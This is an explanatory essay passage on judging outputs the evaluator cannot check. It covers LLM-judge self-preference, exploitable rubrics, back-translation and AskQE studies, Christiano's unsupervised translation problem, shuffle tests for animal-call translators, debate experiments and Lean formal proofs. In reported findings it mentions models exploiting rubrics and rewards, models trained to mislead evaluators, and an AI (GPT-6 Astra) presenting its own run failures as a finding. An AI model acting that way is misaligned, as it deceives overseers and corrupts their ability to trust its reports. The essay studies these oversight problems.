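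More capable judges aren't reliably fairer, even if they should make fewer such errors. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater ability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes came with more of it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. The human work was better by the standards of Epoch's staff, who may have tastes of their own, but a reward based on the models' judgements would steer a model away from the work its users wanted.

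Pombal and colleagues reduced the bias by taking a majority vote among judges from five model families, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. A vote can't remove errors that all the families share, though, and models trained on similar text probably share many.

### Marking errors instead of choosing answers

Like a single score for a translation, a single preference between two answers doesn't show what was wrong. Three remedies resemble MQM.

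The nearest equivalent is feedback on particular stretches of text. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), used marked errors to train separate reward models for factual mistakes, irrelevance and missing information. The assistant received rewards for parts of its answer, such as a sentence, instead of one reward at the end. Its long answers improved in both automatic and human evaluation. The researchers could also change the assistant's behaviour by combining the reward models in different proportions, which meant deciding how many irrelevant sentences are as bad as one false one. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether evaluators are harder to mislead when they give this kind of feedback than when they answer yes or no. Even with a very detailed marking scheme, an annotator won't mark an invented statistic they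 believe.

Developers can also ask for separate scores for correctness and style. Nemotron-340B-Reward produces one score for correctness and another for verbosity. To test whether the two measured different things, Liu and colleagues checked whether correct answers scored higher for correctness whatever their length. They did so only for safety prompts, where one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. In maths and programming, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped. Labelling a score "correctness" doesn't enable a model to detect errors it couldn't detect before, and raters who can't separate correctness from style will pass that confusion on to the model through the training data.

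The third remedy is to reward an answer for each rubric criterion it meets. A language model often writes the rubric, and a weak rubric is easy to exploit. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for 45 deliberately difficult cases, then had Claude Opus 5 look for ways to exploit them. Claude Opus 5's own rubrics were exploitable in 36% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's in 42%, and those of the small Claude Haiku 4.5 in 98%. Rubrics for ordinary cases should be harder to exploit. Claude Opus 5's first place is hard to interpret because it was also the attacker and the final judge of what counted as an exploit, but the gap between the strongest and weakest writers is too large to come from that alone.

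Averaging scores can hide a serious failure even when people write the rubric. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria on Epoch's tasks, yet staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report with that flaw can still meet most criteria for clarity, layout and working code, just as a translation that omits the warning can still preserve 29 of 30 fragments.

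Average scores also hide opposite faults. On *RM-Bench*, BTRM-Qwen2 and SOLAR differ by only a tenth of a point overall. But SOLAR picks the right answer twice as often on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and does far worse on the easy ones, where the right answer has it. The average gives equal weight to easy, normal and hard comparisons. A developer worried about persuasive errors would give the hard ones more weight and choose SOLAR.

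One alternative to choosing weights is to multiply. Chen and colleagues train their judge to list the differences between two answers, label each as material (such as a factual error) or immaterial (such as length), and base its verdict on the material ones. They then compute

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (share of the known material differences that it found)

A judge that fully identifies two of three known differences scores 2/3 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge that reaches the right verdict by noticing only that one answer is longer also scores 0. If the two parts were added instead of multiplied, a good mark on one could make up for failing the other.

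On *RM-Bench*, the method made the judge better at recognising correct answers. Chen and colleagues also used the judge to train assistants, but they measured those assistants by how often their answers beat a rival's in automatic comparisons, where a persuasive error can win. The multiplication also requires the correct verdict, which came from labels in existing collections of preferences. A larger language model wrote the list of material differences. If a confident mistake fooled the original rater, training rewards the judge for making the same error.

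## How can someone judge an answer they cannot check?

Like the hotel clerk who reads only English, someone who writes in English for an Italian reader but knows no Italian can't tell whether a translation is faithful. The writer also can't judge the translation's fluency, as the clerk can. But the writer knows what the text should mean, and most of the aids that researchers have tested use that knowledge.

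### Translating the translation back

The simplest aid is back-translation. The writer runs the output through a translation system in the other direction and compares the result with the original. Suppose the first system drops the negation and translates "We don't speak Italian" as "Parliamo italiano". The back-translation will probably be "We speak Italian", and the writer will notice that "don't" is missing.

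A match between the original text and its back-translation is only weak evidence that the translation is good. For example, a system might translate "It's raining cats and dogs" word for word as "Piove cani e gatti", which means nothing to an Italian who doesn't know the English idiom. If the system translates back just as literally, the original sentence returns intact. It also returns intact if the system leaves it in English throughout. A mismatch doesn't prove that the translation is bad either, because the mistake may have happened in the translation back.

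Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, note that translation researchers have long criticised back-translation for these reasons, but people still use it all the time. They describe an earlier study in which people booked hotel rooms in a language they didn't speak. Back-translation made them much more confident in the translations without improving the translations themselves.

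Their own experiment compared back-translation with warnings from a quality estimation model. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese read 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations. They first decided, without help, whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation of each sentence, and the other 30 saw each translation labeled as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it. Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

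Mehandru and colleagues scored the decisions by confidence-weighted accuracy. A right decision added the physician's confidence rating, from 1 to 5, divided by 5, and a wrong decision subtracted the same amount, so confident mistakes lowered the score the most. The average, presumably out of a maximum of 100, rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels but hardly changed with back-translation, going from 7.9 to 8.6.

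For the most dangerous translations, back-translation did better. The table shows how many physicians correctly held each one back.

| Part of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 week of clonazepam bridge" | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| "Doxycycline 100mg twice per day for seven days" | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |

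A "bridge" is a short course of a drug that tides the patient over, but the Chinese translation merged the word with the drug's name. The model gave this translation its lowest label, so both aids exposed the error. It labelled the other two translations as keeping most of their meaning, and nearly two thirds of the physicians who saw that label would have given patients the sentence about the knee. Of the nine translations that the bilingual physicians rated as moderately risky or worse, the model gave only two its lowest label and gave two its highest.

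Back-translation helped physicians catch dangerous errors but did not improve their overall score, because they did worse than the label group on the adequate translations. Mistakes introduced by translating back probably made good translations look doubtful, so the physicians may have caught some of the errors through general suspicion. That could still be an acceptable trade-off in a hospital, since a bad translation can harm a patient, while withholding a good one takes up an interpreter's time.

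In daily use, a suspicious physician would raise many more false alarms for each error caught than in this study, because the researchers deliberately picked error-prone sentences. In an earlier study they cite, 8% of Chinese translations and 2% of Spanish ones carried a risk of significant harm. The physicians had more confidence in the labels (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6), although more of the dangerous errors went undetected with the labels.

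### Asking the same question twice

A small difference between a long message and its back-translation is easy to overlook. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) breaks the comparison into questions. Language models list the facts in the source and write roughly three questions about them. A model then answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. Suppose the source is "We don't speak Italian", the back-translation is "We speak Italian", and one question is "Do the guests speak Italian?" The model answers "no" from the source and "yes" from the back-translation, which shows the writer where the translation may be wrong.

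AskQE has trouble with differences of degree. If "a small dose" becomes "a very small dose", the two answers might be "small" and "very small", which score .67 on shared words, whereas "yes" and "no" score 0. The questions also come from the source, so they may not cover text that a translation adds, like the drifting passages in CoDrift. Planted additions that changed the meaning did lower the scores, though. If the back-translation hides an error, as it did with the "cats and dogs" idiom, all the answers will match. Ki and colleagues expected this to be rare with a good translation system. They thought that back-translation would at worst make their method reject good translations, but the idiom shows how it could also make the method accept bad ones.

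For planted errors, the answers' average overlap was .815 when the translation had a spelling mistake and .496 when it had an altered meaning. For errors made by translation systems, the average varied much less, from .736 for neutral errors to .688 for critical ones.

Ki and colleagues also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation based on a metric's score. AskQE led to the right decision 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best other metric. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only when the number of mismatched answers passed five, was right 74.19% of the time. Each translation had 3.4 questions on average, so that rule must have accepted nearly all of them. Accepting every translation would probably have been right almost as often as using AskQE.

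In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki and colleagues asked 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Bilingual annotators judged 10 of the 20 translations safe. Participants decided first without help, then again with one of four aids.

| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
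|---|---|---|---|
| Errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions with both answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The questions did significantly better than the highlights and the explanations, but not significantly better than plain back-translation. The highlights were the only aid that didn't significantly improve decisions, perhaps because they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read.

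The explanations were short paragraphs in good English about the translation's quality. Participants rated them as helpful as back-translation (4.39 out of 5 for both), but the explanations led people to abandon a right decision almost twice as often. A reader who doesn't know Spanish can check neither the explanation nor the translation it describes. Back-translations and paired answers can be wrong too, but the reader can compare them with an English text and find any disagreement.

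The errors in this study were artificial, since GPT-4o had inserted them into good human translations. With every aid except the explanations, people were better at approving good translations than at rejecting bad ones, so they missed many harmful errors even with the best aid. None of this helps the hotel clerk much, because a back-translation of "We do speak Italian" would be in Italian, and the clerk couldn't compare it with the guest's message.

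### When nobody knows both languages

In all these experiments, bilingual people decided which translations were good. *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a case where no such people exist. Developers train a language model on plenty of English and Klingon, an alien language, but they have no text in both, and nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each language, so it has presumably learned a lot about what Klingon words mean. Christiano asks how to train it to explain Klingon to an English speaker as well as it can. That would include admitting uncertainty, for instance by saying that a word means a small animal, perhaps something like a frog.

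Human feedback doesn't work here, because a rater who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two explanations is more accurate. Christiano also considers debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". Each could point to passages that contain the word. But a single passage is weak evidence, and to interpret it the debaters must agree on what the rest of the sentence means, which may be just as hard. A model may also be unable to cite its evidence, just as a person can know Spanish well without remembering the thousands of sentences that taught them a word's meaning.

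Christiano tentatively proposes training a second model, a helper, to explain Klingon phrases to a person. The person uses the explanations to guess the next word in a real Klingon text, and training rewards the helper when the guesses are right. The correct word is already in the text, so the guesses can be checked without a bilingual speaker. People then use the same helper to judge translations, and developers train a translator on their judgements.

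A reader of the post objected that the helper could succeed without explaining anything. If a text lists fruit and the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could just give the person that word, or invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The person would guess correctly either way. Christiano's scheme depends on favouring helpers that explain meanings over ones that leak answers. Christiano admits in the post that nobody has a credible way to do this for complex programs, and calls the idea a "vague hope".

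Christiano uses translation as an example, but his concern extends to any judgement that a model bases on patterns in more data than a person could examine. If a model recommends a business plan based on such patterns, the user must either trust the recommendation or do without it.

### Shuffling a conversation

Translating whale communication is a real version of the Klingon problem. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory of how translation could be possible without parallel texts, even when the two sides discuss different subjects in differently structured languages. The theory left open how anyone would know whether such a translator worked. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with three English versions of one passage in Santali, a language of India. One is about a religious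 text, another about a railway in Patna, and another about children and wild animals. All three read like real articles, and a reader without a reference translation can't tell which is faithful.

Their proposed test has three steps.

1. Split a recorded exchange into turns, according to which animal is calling.
2. Translate each turn by itself, so that the system can't make up a story that links them.
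3. Show a language model the translated turns in their true order and in a shuffled order, and ask which reads more naturally.

The score is the share of comparisons that the true order wins, and guessing would give about .5. An exchange of *k* turns has *k*! − 1 wrong orders, or 23 for four turns. For longer exchanges, the researchers sample from these orders. In their experiments they used ten and showed each pair twice, with the positions swapped.

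Suppose a correct translation of three turns is "Do you speak Italian?", "No, we don't" and "Then I'll find you an interpreter." Any other order makes less sense, so the translation scores well. A system that ignored the source and printed a random English sentence for each turn would score about .5, because no order of unrelated sentences is better than another. So the shuffle test can detect a bad translation that would get full marks for fluency.

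But a translation can pass the test and still be wrong. If the second turn came out as "Yes, we do", the exchange would be odd, but the question would still belong before the answer, so the true order would probably be preferred. If the system wrote "Russian" for "Italian" throughout, the exchange would still make perfect sense. A score above .5 shows that the translations preserve something from the source that depends on order. That could be the full meaning, or little more than which calls are greetings and which are farewells.

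Even a perfect translation can fail this test. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that repeatedly call "I'm here. Where are you?" to one another. Shuffling those calls changes almost nothing, so a flawless translator would score only about 0.5.

Paradise and colleagues tested the method where they could check it, using fifteen language models to translate from human languages with little data and from ten invented languages. The shuffle scores correlated highly with scores based on reference translations. This is good evidence that the test can separate better translators from worse ones when the order of the source matters, but nobody knows whether order matters in whale calls. The models also hadn't trained to pass the test, and training can change what a test measures. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) reports that a model trained on an earlier version of the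 shuffle task got 97.8% right, but argues that researchers who want to learn about coherence should test only models without such training.

Paradise and colleagues also argue that researchers may not need to play sounds to animals and watch how they respond, which costs more than recording them and can disturb them. Suppose one such experiment costs as much as 2,400 recordings. In their mathematical model, a researcher with a quarter of the budget could use recordings alone and, with 99% probability, find a translator whose average loss is within about .05 of the best that many experiments could find, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researcher chooses how to measure loss. If the measure is the shuffle test, the theorem applies only to performance on that test, and a translator that does well on it might still turn every "Italian" into "Russian".

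### Do critiques and debates supply evidence?

An aid for judging AI answers in general can fail as the Spanish explanations did, by giving the judge more text to take on trust. If a critic tells the hotel clerk only that "We do speak Italian" is a poor translation, the clerk has no way to check that opinion. The critic can provide something to check by pointing to "non" in the guest's message and to a dictionary that translates it as "not".

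Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming and logic problems with known answers. One model wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, running on the same model, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which the first model argued to the judge without a critic. They calculated F1 separately for correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

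| Debater and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. On the programming problems, for example, a critic could name an input for which the program would fail, and the judge could work through that case. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those pairs also checked much less after a critic had responded, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise.

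Both conditions failed together in those pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The Qwen gain also fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the method could use less computation.

Earlier studies fit the idea that evidence matters more than argument. Elasky and colleagues describe experiments in which debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Debate helped because the debaters could reveal parts of it, but it helped less when the judge could read the passage too. Other studies found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems.

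People who judge a debate about unfamiliar facts usually can't verify what the debaters tell them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Non-experts chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

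Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while the accuracy of people who questioned a single model arguing for one side fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. Abandoning their first impressions and guessing at random would have produced more than half the gain. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and at that size 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. When groups of judges took weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is stronger evidence that debate can lead people towards the truth.

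Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When several copies of the same model deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with a wrong one, so wrong answers seem to have been more persuasive in these groups. The pattern reversed when the judges were different models.

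The debaters in both experiments were not trained to win. A model trained to persuade a judge has the same incentive as the models that learned from human feedback to mislead evaluators. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training through debate raised accuracy on maths problems but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. In another, models trained through debate exploited the reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate may therefore be better than a single persuasive answer, but a persuasive debater could still mislead the judge.

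### A checker that ignores style

Mathematicians can have a proof checked without anyone finding it convincing. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is worked out down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that software normally checks it. Lean, the program mathematicians use most, accepts or rejects a proof based on whether every step is valid, regardless of how elegant the proof is.

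Such proofs used to take enormous effort. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read those lines to know the proof is valid, but someone has to run them through Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how the blog's author ran out of memory on an ordinary machine and declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores.

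Someone must also read the statement of the theorem, because Lean can't check whether it is the one the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a one-line Lean version that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural number. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

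Someone would eventually notice that slip, because a false statement has no valid proof. A slip that leaves the statement true is harder to catch. Suppose someone adds the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *a*ⁿ alone is larger than *c*ⁿ, so the statement is trivially true. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name and the word "verified" would think it was Fermat's theorem.

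Turning a theorem into Lean is a kind of translation, and a person who can't read Lean is in the same position as the clerk. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the results. Xena reports that in around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, for example, the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the paper's main theorem, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed it did.

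Formal checking still leaves the reader much less to do. For a theorem like Fermat's, someone who knows both mathematics and Lean can compare one line of code with the theorem and let the software check the other 13 million. The reader has more to read when the statement depends on complicated definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library just to state it.

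The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is harder still. The company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI. The Xena blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and thinks the proof's existence is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would have been false and Lean would have rejected any proof. But if a definition was too broad and let in groups that don't belong, every finite simple group could still be on the list, and Lean would accept the proof.
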